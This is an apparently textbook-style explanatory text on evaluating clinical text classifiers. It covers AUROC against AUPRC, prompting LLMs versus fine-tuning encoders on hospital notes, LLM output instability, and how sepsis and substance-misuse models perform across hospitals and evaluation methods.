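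Two imaginary classifiers each rank 1,000 patients, ten of whom have the condition. Classifier A puts nine of those ten in the first nine places and the tenth in place 500. Classifier B puts all ten in places 11 to 20, below ten patients without the condition.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| AUPRC | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Cases found among the top 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Cases found among the top 20 | 9 | 10 |
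| Flags needed to find all ten | 500 | 20 |

A consult team that can see only ten patients should choose A, which has the higher AUPRC. A hospital that must not miss anyone should choose B, which has the higher AUROC, even though the condition is equally rare in both situations. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when missed cases are the main harm or when nobody yet knows how the tool will be used, and AUPRC when false positives are much worse than missed cases.

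Their argument is about comparing models and doesn't make a high AUROC reassuring. They concede that AUROC may be a poor way to communicate performance when a condition is rare. The simplest remedy is to report the PPV and sensitivity at the cutoff the hospital plans to use, along with the number of alerts. Those figures would have shown the problem at Rush without either curve.

AUPRC can also mislead, because its chance level changes with prevalence. Andersen and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.97 and an AUROC of 0.70 for predicting survival among hospital patients with sepsis, one of their ten tasks. These figures make sense only if survival was the positive class. Since 92.6 percent of the patients survived, random guessing would then have given an AUPRC of about 0.93.

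McDermott and colleagues also show that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups in which the condition is more common, because more of their patients rank near the top. They simulated two groups with prevalences of 5 and 1 percent and repeatedly picked the best of several random changes to a ranking. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC made it worse in the 1 percent group. On four real data sets the effect was weaker, and inconsistent where the groups had similar prevalences. Their proof assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated for the low-prevalence group. At Rush, the questionnaire found opioid misuse in about 1.9 percent of admissions of non-Hispanic Black patients and 0.8 percent of those of non-Hispanic white patients. A developer who used AUPRC to choose between versions of that classifier would therefore need to check the results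 for each group separately.

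## Language models that classify from written instructions

A hospital with only ten labelled notes about a rare condition has too few to train a classifier, but it can write a description of the condition. A large language model can then use that description to classify notes without labelled examples, a method called zero-shot classification.

### From instructions to a label

The prompt contains a definition of the class, the note, and the required answer format. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and a program converts the answer into a label. Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues (2025) print a full prompt in *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*. They told the model to use only the text provided, leave out anything the patient denied, include only symptoms from the days or weeks before admission, and return at most ten phrases of one to three words.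 They also restricted the tokens the model could produce so that every answer was a valid list. Free-form answers are less dependable. In tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, one older model, Qwen 1 14B, gave no usable answer to 65 percent of the questions.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested Typed Decision Models, a newer type of model that takes a text and a question and returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. A developer can compare that probability with a threshold. Jev, the model they tested most, rounds to two decimal places, so it returns 0.00 for risks of both 0.001 and 0.004. This matters for conditions that affect 1 patient in 1,000.

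Written instructions remove the need for a training set, and with it the risk of overfitting to a few hundred notes or learning from wrong labels. Someone still has to define the condition, and only a labelled test set can show how well the model applies the definition. That test set needs as many patients as one for any other classifier. If the condition is rare, most alerts can still be false.

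Leakage is also still a problem. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could tell from discharge summaries which patients had died in hospital, and the best AUROC was 0.98. The researchers had deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased", but they acknowledge the leakage and treat the task as classifying documents rather than predicting death.

### The prompt as the label definition

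Suppose an admission note reads, "Pneumonia. Hx heart failure 2019 due to myocarditis, fully resolved. Normal echo 2021, no cardiac meds." "Hx" means history, and myocarditis is inflammation of the heart muscle. Two developers each want to find patients with a "history of heart failure".

| Instruction | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Answer yes if a clinician has ever diagnosed the patient with heart failure. | Yes |
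| Answer yes if the patient has long-standing heart failure that is still present. | No |

Both instructions are reasonable, because clinicians use "history of" for both past and chronic illnesses. The first would suit a study of patient outcomes after heart failure, and the second a tool that warns doctors before they give large amounts of fluid. An LLM that followed either instruction perfectly would still score lower on a test set labelled under the other. The prompt therefore serves the same purpose as an annotation guideline for human readers, and the developer should agree on its wording with clinicians before anyone labels the test notes. Mukherjee and colleagues concede that their prompt did not tell models to separate active conditions from past ones.

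Unstated rules of this kind are a common reason LLMs fall short. Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the published classifiers on 46 sets of general text with Jev, giving it only the label definitions from each paper. Jev scored lower on 34 sets, and on 18 of those they attributed the shortfall mainly to a convention that the label's name did not convey. In one collection of hateful posts, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, assigning it to 85 posts, compared with 150 in the reference labels.

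Stating the conventions helped less than this diagnosis suggests. Adding 65 explanatory sentences to the prompts raised scores by 2.5 points on average, while fully rewriting the prompts raised them by 14.4. An LLM drafted the list of causes, and one of the researchers then checked it.

### LLMs against fine-tuned classifiers

For years the evidence favoured training a classifier over giving a general model written instructions. The review *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* describes a comparison on clinical text in which a fine-tuned clinical encoder beat GPT-3, a much larger general model. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) tested three small LLMs on sorting English, Hindi and Punjabi notes into six categories. Their best F1 in English was 0.22, far below that of the trained encoders. The study limits its conclusion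 to zero-shot use of the models it tested, which included Mistral-7B, a 2023 model.

Larger models do much better. Zhu and colleagues compared 15 LLMs with five encoders at predicting death in hospital from notes from the first 24 hours of MIMIC-III admissions. They fine-tuned the encoders using 8,750 training patients, while the leading LLMs had only instructions. DeepSeek-R1 reached an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 reached 0.898, against 0.880 for GatorTron, the best encoder. The encoders may even have had an advantage, because several of them, including GatorTron, were pre-trained on MIMIC-III notes.

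Zhu and colleagues' claim that LLMs now "decisively outperform" fine-tuned encoders is too strong for this task. The test set had 200 patients, of whom 20 died. With so few deaths, the 95 percent interval around an AUROC of 0.91 extends roughly 0.09 in each direction, and the lead over GatorTron was only 0.03. Testing every model on the same patients makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this interval, but the result is better read as a tie. Even a tie is notable because the LLMs needed no labelled notes for training.

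In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning clearly outperformed prompting. Three clinicians labelled 1,015 passages from maternity notes at Mount Sinai in New York. Each passage contained a word such as "noncompliant" or "pleasant", which the clinicians judged to be stigmatizing, privileging or neutral in context.

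| Method | F1 at Mount Sinai | F1 on MIMIC-IV notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, instructions only | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Same, with the word to judge named | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Same, with optimised instructions and examples | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| GatorTron, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.66 |

The jump from 0.34 to 0.78 suggests that the first prompt left out part of the task. The clinicians had seen the word highlighted, but the prompt did not tell the model which word to judge. GatorTron still scored 0.12 higher than the best prompt, which is evidence for training. On 275 passages from Boston, however, about half of that lead disappeared. GatorTron had apparently learned how these clinicians read maternity notes in particular, which is useful if the hospital will use the classifier only on those notes.

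The most recent comparison, by Šuppa and Kopčan, used general text rather than hospital notes. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets, including five of the six with only two possible labels. It matched or beat the published method on only 4 of the 38 test sets where that method had been trained on the collection's own labels. Šuppa and Kopčan then measured how much of the gap each approach closed with 500 training labels plus a validation set. The median was 59 percent for fine-tuned encoders, 72 percent for Jev with rewritten questions and calibration, and 97 percent for a fine-tuned LLM, Qwen3.8-27B.

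For a yes-or-no question about a condition that notes name explicitly, a strong LLM with a careful prompt is now a reasonable first choice. Labelled notes still help when the classes depend on local judgement, and the best use of them may be to fine-tune an LLM rather than an encoder. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on hospital notes, so a hospital with a few hundred labels should compare prompting and fine-tuning on its own notes.

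### Open-weight and proprietary models

Hospitals often prefer open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they can run them on their own computers and keep patient records in-house. On the 380 notes that Mukherjee and colleagues used, the best open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, did as well as the proprietary ones, with an F1 of 0.73 compared with 0.72 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.71 for GPT-4o. All three models date from 2024. Reports with a fixed structure are easier to classify. In *Who labels best?*, which used reports of CT scans for blood clots in the lung, the best open-weight models and GPT-4 variants both reached 0.98, compared with 0.81 for a rule-based program.

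A model's size affects its reliability more than who owns it. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) had open models repeat a chart review of 10,659 adults in Calgary. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, had a mean sensitivity of 0.97 but a PPV of 0.4. The smallest version of Qwen 1.5 in the Mukherjee study was more extreme, with a sensitivity of 1.00 and a PPV of 0.15. The 29 conditions were present in 15 percent of note and condition pairs, so the model had answered yes for nearly every pair.

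An average over conditions can also hide poor performance on the one a hospital cares about. For drug abuse, the average F1 was 0.12 for Llama models and 0.18 for Qwen models, against 0.77 for Claude and 0.76 for GPT. These figures give a developer of an opioid screener reason to test that condition separately. They do not establish that a large open-weight model would fail, because the open-weight averages include many tiny models and only nine of the 380 notes recorded drug abuse.

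### Symptoms from 93,674 admission notes

Pak and colleagues carried out one of the largest extractions from hospital notes to date. They began with 104,248 adults admitted through the emergency departments of five Massachusetts hospitals between 2015 and 2022 who had a blood culture and intravenous antibiotics within 24 hours of arrival. All had possible infection, and fewer than half had sepsis. The team used Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model run on local computers without fine-tuning, to list the symptoms in the admission notes. A program then matched the model's phrases to a vocabulary of 404 signs and symptoms, and 93,674 patients received at least one label.

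An infectious disease physician from the team labelled 303 of the notes following the same instructions, and a second physician labelled 100 of those. Neither saw the model's answers.

| | LLM, marked against first physician | First physician, marked against second | LLM, marked against second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| PPV | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
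| Accuracy | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

The accuracy is uninformative because each note had 404 possible labels and only four or five applied, so a program that listed no symptoms would have been right about 98.9 percent of the time. The fairest comparison is between the LLM and the first physician, both scored against the same reader. The LLM had somewhat lower sensitivity and PPV than the physician, but two physicians who followed the same instructions also disagreed often. The LLM did better on every measure than diagnosis codes, the usual source of symptom data in large studies.

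Labels of this quality are good enough to find patterns across thousands of patients. Redness, for example, was much more common in patients whose cultures grew MRSA, a bacterium resistant to many antibiotics, than in those with resistant gram-negative bacteria. For an individual patient, though, about a third of the listed symptoms would not match a physician's list. *LLM Accurately Extracted Presenting Signs and Symptoms of Sepsis* (MacKenzie, 2025), a trade news item, describes the model as proprietary and as accurate as physicians. It also quotes a commentary in the same journal that called the LLM "better suited to automating simple tasks" than to taking part in clinical decisions.

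### Different answers to the same question

A trained classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same note the same score every time, but an LLM's score often varies between runs. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* uses "repeatability" for agreement under identical conditions and "reproducibility" for agreement when specified conditions change, such as the user or the set-up.

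Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 70 requests to 14 commercial services, five times on each of two days. Each request asked whether documents about a medical device met a requirement, and the possible answers were "satisfied", "not satisfied" and "cannot determine". Twelve of the 14 services changed at least one label between runs. Within one day, the number of requests with a changed label ranged from 0 to 18.

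Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always pick its most probable next token, but its answers can still vary. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) explains that graphics processors round their sums, that the rounding depends on the order of the additions, and that one changed token early in an answer alters everything after it. Some services no longer accept the setting. Suzuki removed the variation by running an open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, with software that makes each result independent of the other requests in progress. All 700 answers were then byte-for-byte identical.

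This instability does not show in average scores. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, three runs had similar overall performance, but any two agreed on only 95.1 to 96.6 percent of 408 labels. At that rate, about 40 of 1,000 admissions would get a different answer on a second run. Taking the majority answer from several runs, as COMPOSER-LLM does with three, makes such changes rarer but does not correct mistakes that the model makes consistently.

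In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) wrote one task in three ways: as continuous prose, as an instruction to quote evidence first, and as a questionnaire. Murin ran each version on 1,500 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries with two sizes of GPT-5.4 at temperature zero. With the larger model, changing the wording changed the main reason for admission, chosen from 47 options, for about one note in eight. Switching from the small to the large model under the same wording changed it for 46 to 48 percent of notes.

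Murin also had the models mark 17 facts, such as shock or active substance use, as "yes", "no" or "not documented". Only 1.9 percent of the disagreements between wordings were between "yes" and "no", while about 69 percent were between "no" and "not documented". Merging those two answers eliminated the latter disagreements and raised the median kappa between wordings from 0.68 to 0.91 for the larger model. A developer who needs to know only who has a condition can therefore avoid much of the instability by not asking the model to separate "no" from "not documented", but this won't work for a screening programme that must tell "denies opioid use" from a note that never mentions opioids.

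**Between versions.** A supplier can change a service without changing its name. In Suzuki's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash returned the same labels in all five runs on each day through both of Google's routes, but one or two labels differed between the days, although the model identifier had not changed. A one-day test would have missed this difference. Stability can also depend on the route. Claude Haiku 4.5's full output varied on 31 of the 70 requests through Anthropic's own service and on 2 through Amazon's.

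Announced upgrades carry a related risk, because an upgrade can change the balance of errors even when it improves the overall score, and it can also lower the score. In the Mukherjee study, Qwen 2 72B had a sensitivity of 0.69 and a PPV of 0.77, while its successor, Qwen 2.5 72B, had 0.58 and 0.81. A hospital that upgraded without changing its prompt would miss about ten more of every 100 patients with a condition, while seeing slightly more accurate alerts. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* recommends running open models locally, locking their weights and logging every prompt. Hospitals that use a commercial service can protect themselves by regularly rerunning a fixed set of labelled notes and comparing the answers one by one.

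### Unsupported findings, stated confidence and long records

An LLM can justify a wrong answer with a finding that the record does not contain. Clinicians working with Zhu and colleagues read the explanations behind 60 false positives and found factual errors in 28 percent, such as wrong values or a disease the patient did not have. The sample contained only one false negative, which involved flawed reasoning.

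Developers can ask the model to quote its evidence, and a simple program can check that the quotation appears in the note. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), GPT-5.4 backed about 98 percent of its clinical claims with verbatim quotes in each of three rounds, while Claude Haiku 4.5 backed 56 to 59 percent. A genuine quotation may still not support the answer, as when a model cites "mother had OUD" as evidence that the patient misuses opioids. Quotations also vary more than labels. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 of Suzuki's 70 requests through Anthropic's service and changed the passages it cited on 23, so a clinician who reopened a case might find different evidence for the same conclusion.

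When a language model writes that it is "85 percent certain", it produces the figure as it produces any other text, and nothing ties the figure to how often such patients have the condition. The clinicians in the ClinicRealm study judged the stated confidence inappropriate in 8 of the 60 false positives. The probabilities from Typed Decision Models are more useful, but like the scores of any trained classifier, they need checking against labelled cases. Šuppa and Kopčan looked at six test sets on which Jev was less accurate than the published method. On three of them, Jev usually reached the published accuracy when it answered only the 41 to 87 percent of items on which it was most confident. A hospital could send the remaining notes to a human reader.

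It is harder to say how often LLMs miss details in very long records, because most of these tests used short texts. Pak and colleagues supplied only the history of the present illness, and the median prompt was 436 tokens. The model tended to list symptoms in the order they appeared in the note rather than by severity, so with a limit of ten, the symptoms mentioned late were probably most at risk of omission. Mukherjee and colleagues found no loss of performance on longer notes, and the open-weight models improved, but the typical note had 1,000 to 1,600 words, while a patient's whole stay can produce dozens of notes.

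Adding material to the prompt can make classification worse. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 structured data along with the discharge summary, its AUROC for death fell from 0.98 to 0.92. Searching the record for relevant passages first keeps the prompt short but leaves out any that the search misses.

### LLMs as labellers and judges

LLMs can also write labels for others to use, mainly to save time. In the lung clot study, eight radiologists needed 32.8 hours to label all the reports, with an F1 of 0.92. A workflow that applied rules first and sent only the failures to an LLM took one hour and reached an F1 of 0.99. The task was to extract facts from finished, structured reports, so the time saving may not carry over to progress notes. A developer can then train a small encoder on such labels. This gives the hospital a fixed model that is inexpensive to run but tends to inherit the LLM's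 systematic mistakes.

Using one LLM to check another is risky because the two can agree by making the same mistakes. Suppose each misclassifies 10 of 100 notes on a yes-or-no question. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on about 82 notes and are both wrong on about one of those. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on all 100 and are both wrong on ten. Shared mistakes are plausible when models learn from similar text. Mukherjee and colleagues used one LLM to convert free-text answers into yes or no, and three other LLMs largely agreed with it. The researchers acknowledge that a misleading phrase could have caused all four to make the same mistake.

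Murin chose among three wordings of the prompt by scoring each against a consensus drawn from up to 15 rules based on diagnosis codes, 8 text patterns and 96 votes derived from the LLM's own answers. Murin then used the best-scoring prompt to label 331,793 admissions, but acknowledges that the score partly measures the model's agreement with itself.

*Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) describes a system in which two LLMs extract symptoms from the notes of patients with a rare neurological disorder. Many apparent errors were disagreements about how severe a symptom had to be to count. Counting those cases as correct would have raised the measured accuracy, but the paper rejects relabelling errors after the fact. Correcting the labels would require people to judge the notes again, using a severity threshold stated in both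 the annotators' guideline and the prompt.

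## Performance at other hospitals and in later years

Developers train a classifier on notes from particular hospitals and years, but clinicians use it on later notes, often at other hospitals. Internal validation tests the classifier on held-out patients from the same hospital and period. It can detect overfitting but not reliance on local habits, because the test notes have the same templates, abbreviations and coding practices as the training notes. Temporal validation uses patients from the same hospital in a later period, so it can show the effect of a new template, a change in staffing or a pandemic. Only external validation, which uses patients from a different institution, can show whether the classifier works where those local habits are absent.

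When a classifier performs worse in an external test, the cause is often unclear because the patients, the notes and usually the labels all change at once.

### Why note classifiers travel badly

If a hospital's admission template prints "Illicit drugs: denies" unless a nurse changes it, a classifier trained there learns to give the phrase almost no weight. At a second hospital, where clinicians type the phrase only after asking the patient, it is useful evidence, but the classifier still ignores it. Abbreviations cause similar trouble because many are invented locally. Concept extraction helps when two hospitals use different standard terms for one idea, but it cannot map an abbreviation that is missing from its vocabulary. A change of language is harder still, and rules such as ConText's need a new list of trigger phrases for each language.

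Hospitals also name and divide their notes differently, so a classifier built to read a "social work assessment" may have no such note to read elsewhere. The developers of SMART-AI, a substance-misuse classifier described below, avoided choosing note types by using every note written in the first 24 hours. Progress notes, emergency department notes and admission histories made up just under half of the 664,836 notes they collected.

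Patients also differ between hospitals. The strongest sign of opioid misuse for SMART-AI was the word "heroin", which suits Chicago, where its training patients lived. In places where people mostly take counterfeit pills containing fentanyl, clinicians write different words. Coding habits vary too, so when the labels are billing codes, the same note can be labeled positive at one hospital and negative at another.

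*Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* describes a language model, Mistral-24B, fine-tuned on notes from a sleep and neurology centre in Bern, Switzerland. Its F1 averaged over conditions was 0.92 on Bern notes and, without further training, 0.88 on 250 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, the Boston collection. Bern clinicians often list a stroke patient's other illnesses together in a section on risk factors, and the model may have learned to look for such clusters. The classifier of biased language in maternity notes lost much more, with its F1 falling from 0.96 in New York to 0.66 in Boston. Classifiers that find a named disease probably transfer better than those that reproduce a local group's judgement of tone.

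AI scribes, which draft a note from a recording of the visit, could change how notes are written within a single hospital. A drafted note may spell out what a hurried doctor would abbreviate, or record more of what the patient denied. If only some clinicians use a scribe, the classifier would receive two styles of note, and its average performance could obscure worse performance on one of them. A hospital can check by comparing sensitivity and PPV on AI-drafted and clinician-typed notes from the same months, using labels that do not come from the notes.

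### SMART-AI in 2020 and at a second hospital

Afshar, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm*, tested a note classifier, SMART-AI, in a later year and at another hospital. This neural network reads concept codes from the first 24 hours of notes and estimates separate probabilities of alcohol, opioid and other drug misuse. The researchers developed it at Rush, the Chicago hospital where they had earlier tested an opioid classifier trained at Loyola. Between October 2017 and December 2019, Rush staff screened the 54,915 patients in the development data with questionnaires, and 1,921 (3.5 percent) misused at least one substance. The researchers trained candidate models on 90 percent of these data and chose between them using the rest.

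The temporal test covered 16,917 screened admissions to Rush in 2020. The external test covered 1,991 adults admitted to Loyola between 2007 and 2017. Loyola had no screening programme, so trained annotators read the charts and judged whether patients misused alcohol or opioids.

| | Alcohol | Opioids | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush 2020, AUROC | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Rush 2020, AUPRC | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
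| Rush 2020, sensitivity | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Rush 2020, PPV | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Loyola, AUROC | 0.88 | 0.94 | not tested |
| Loyola, AUPRC | 0.92 | 0.91 | not tested |

The AUPRCs were higher at Loyola because a much larger share of that sample were cases, which raises the chance level, so they don't show that the classifier improved. The AUROC fell by 0.08 for alcohol and 0.05 for opioids, but the change of hospital may be only part of the reason. Some of Loyola's notes were more than ten years older than the training notes, and the labels came from chart review instead of questionnaires. Chart review probably helped the classifier, since the annotators read the same kind of text that the classifier uses. Afshar and colleagues note that they have not tested SMART-AI in a rural region.

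The Loyola test revealed differences between models that had performed almost equally well at Rush. A deep averaging network, which averages the embeddings of all the codes in a record, had an AUROC for opioid misuse of 0.98 at Rush in 2020, close to the chosen network's 0.99, but only 0.78 at Loyola. The AUROC of logistic regression fell from 0.99 to 0.90. For alcohol misuse, logistic regression did as well at Loyola as the chosen network, which has more than 12 million parameters.

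The pandemic reduced screening at Rush from 70 percent of admissions to 54 percent in 2020. Among screened patients, the share who misused a substance rose from 3.5 to 6 percent. The 70 and 54 percent figures are the shares of patients screened, although the paper's discussion calls the fall a change in prevalence. If only the prevalence had changed, correcting for it would multiply the predicted odds by about 1.8. It is unclear whether misuse became more common or staff screened a different group of patients.

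Afshar and colleagues recalibrated the scores for 2020 and chose a cutoff of 0.05 during the same test. The sensitivities and PPVs in the table are therefore for the adjusted tool and are probably slightly too high. These adjustments hardly affect the AUROCs.

### Error rates by patient group

Afshar and colleagues also compared SMART-AI's errors across groups in the 2020 data, counting misuse of any substance.

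| Group | Share of cases missed | Share of flags that were wrong | Share of patients without misuse who were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic Black | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Hispanic | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Women | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Men | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Aged 18 to 44 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Aged 45 or older | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

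The abstract gives a false positive rate of 0.03 for both Black and White patients, but the paper's table gives 0.03 for Black patients and 0.01 for White patients. The other figures imply that, among patients without recorded misuse, SMART-AI flagged about 26 of every 1,000 Black patients and about 14 of every 1,000 White patients. Recorded misuse was more common among Black patients (7.2 percent against 5.7 percent), which by itself would have made a smaller share of their flags wrong. The gap in the share of wrong flags therefore comes from the difference in false positive rates. The paper calls these rates "similar", which understates the difference.

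Afshar and colleagues suggest that the system may overestimate risk in Black patients. Their training data contained many middle-aged Black patients who used heroin, because of Chicago's long heroin epidemic. The labels could also be wrong. If some patients denied drug use to the screener but not to the doctor, correct flags were counted as wrong. Clinicians may also record suspicions about some patients more readily than about others. Reviewers would have to examine a random sample of flagged and unflagged patients from each group, without seeing the flags, to tell these explanations apart.

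Many of the "wrong" flags may not have been simple mistakes. Of the 1,091 patients SMART-AI flagged, 982 had a diagnosis code for substance misuse. About a quarter of the flags were wrong according to the questionnaires, so more than half of those must have been for patients with such a code. This evidence is weak because coders read the same notes as the classifier.

### The patients nobody screened

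The error rates describe only patients who completed a questionnaire. Between 2017 and 2019, 25,715 of 86,282 hospitalised patients (30 percent) did not complete one. They were older than the patients who did, and a larger share of them died in hospital or left against medical advice. This makes sense because staff cannot easily interview someone who is very ill or leaves early.

The unscreened patients missing from the test may include more opioid misuse than the screened ones, because patients with opioid misuse left against advice more often than any other group in the 2020 data. Older patients taking prescribed painkillers after surgery could also cause a type of false alert that was rare in the test.

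SMART-AI would have flagged another 959 patients whom staff did not screen in 2020. Afshar and colleagues present this as a benefit, but these patients have no labels, so nobody knows how many of the flags were right. Finding patients whom staff miss is the main reason to automate screening, so a hospital that adopts the tool should interview a sample of these patients, or have clinicians review their charts when an interview is impossible.

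### The first Epic sepsis model across hospitals

Researchers have tested sepsis models that use only structured data, not notes, at many hospitals, so these models give better evidence than SMART-AI of how much performance varies between sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 external validation studies of Epic's prediction tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, and averaged the AUROCs for each tool with more than one study. The first Epic Sepsis Model had a mean AUROC of 0.65 (95 percent interval 0.61 to 0.70).

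That mean comes from only three studies. Two took place at the University of Michigan, including the 2021 test, and the third covered nine hospitals in one network. Across those nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. None of the eleven results reached 0.76, the lower end of the range Epic had reported. Sampling error explained less than 1 percent of the variation between the results, so the mean is a poor guide to performance at another hospital.

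According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Of the nine hospitals, the two with the lowest AUROCs had sepsis in about 12 percent of patients, compared with 4 to 5 percent at the two with the highest. Fever and a falling blood count are clearer signs of sepsis in otherwise healthy patients than on a ward where chemotherapy causes both.

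Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, nearly matched the company's figure, averaging 0.79 against 0.80, though results for individual groups of patients ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. Thresholds transferred less well. At a threshold of 45, Epic's End-of-Life Care Index identified 63 percent of deaths within a year among patients with metastatic cancer but only 23 percent among adults aged 65 or older, with specificities of 0.70 and 0.98 respectively.

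In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that most of these studies tested first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can be adapted to each site.

### The newer Epic model in four health systems

The first Epic model was a regression with the same coefficients at every hospital, as Dutta and colleagues explain, while the second is a set of decision trees that each hospital trains locally. Wong and colleagues studied the second version, again on structured data, at four health systems that had each fine-tuned it on their own past patients. They compared the health systems at the score threshold that caught 60 percent of septic patients.

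| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60 percent | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Septic encounters left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its septic patients. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, mainly because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The model did better at Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues think the model detects infections that patients already have when they arrive more easily than those that begin during a complicated stay.

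The last row of the table matters for sensitivity. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. Counting them as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity from 60 to about 42 percent. An alert in the first hour might add little for such patients, but a hospital that expects the model to find 60 percent of all its septic patients would be overestimating its sensitivity.

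Each hospital ran a different version of the model, fitted to its own past patients and used on later ones. These results are therefore closer to four temporal tests and are not external validation in the strict sense.

How researchers count predictions can change a model's measured performance as much as moving it to another hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the newer Epic model when each hospital stay counts once, and 0.62 when each prediction counts. The PPV was 14.5 percent per stay and about 4 percent per prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-stay figures suit a hospital that wants a daily watchlist, while the per-prediction figures are closer to the experience of nurses who respond to every alert.

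### A Boston model in Berlin

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) shows how much the result of an external test depends on the method of evaluation. The researchers trained a neural network on structured data from MIMIC-IV to predict sepsis within six hours. They then ran it unchanged on 40,132 intensive-care stays at the Charité hospital in Berlin and evaluated it in three ways.

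- **Continuous evaluation** counts every hourly prediction, and a prediction is a true case if sepsis began within the next six hours.
- **Fixed-horizon evaluation** takes one prediction per patient, six hours before sepsis began.
- **Peak-score evaluation** takes each patient's highest score.

With continuous evaluation, the AUROC was 0.84 in Boston and 0.67 in Berlin. With fixed-horizon evaluation, it was slightly above 0.84 in Boston and 0.61 in Berlin.

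Patients without sepsis have no onset, so the researchers had to choose where their records should end. If the records run until discharge, a fixed-horizon test compares septic patients six hours before onset with patients about to leave intensive care, who are easy to tell apart. Onset matching instead pairs each patient without sepsis with a septic one and stops both records after the same number of hours. In Boston, matching lowered the fixed-horizon AUROC by 0.14 and the continuous AUROC by 0.06. In Berlin, however, it raised the peak-score AUROC by 0.08. Patients who stay longer have more chances of a high score, which makes long-staying patients without sepsis look ill if their records are not matched.

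The gap between the two cities therefore also depends on the method. With continuous evaluation, it was 0.17 without matching and 0.11 with matching. The researchers prefer continuous evaluation without matching because it resembles the hourly monitoring of real patients and doesn't require knowing when sepsis will begin. This reasoning suits a tool that runs every hour, but not one that scores patients once, on admission.

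The patients, labels and records all differed between Berlin and Boston. In Berlin, 43 percent of patients received drugs to support blood pressure, compared with 13 percent in Boston. For the Berlin labels, antibiotics were the only available evidence of infection. The model's inputs also included a marker for each missing measurement, and these markers can reflect when a particular hospital orders its tests, much as a note template reflects local habits.

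Staff in Berlin would have faced more than twice as many false alarms as staff in Boston. At a threshold that caught 80 percent of cases, with repeat alarms silenced for four hours, each patient without sepsis triggered an average of 0.06 alarms an hour in Boston and 0.14 in Berlin. In a unit with 20 such patients, that is about 29 false alarms a day in Boston and 67 in Berlin.

### Proof in many hospitals or a test in each one

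Some argue that a model should perform well at many hospitals before anyone relies on it. Some models have done so. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Sepsis Watch, a structured-data model from Duke Health, at four emergency department sites of a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 across 205,005 encounters, although an AUPRC of 0.18 to 0.25 means that many alerts would still be false. Testing at several sites can also expose a weak design early, as testing on Loyola's notes did for the deep averaging network.

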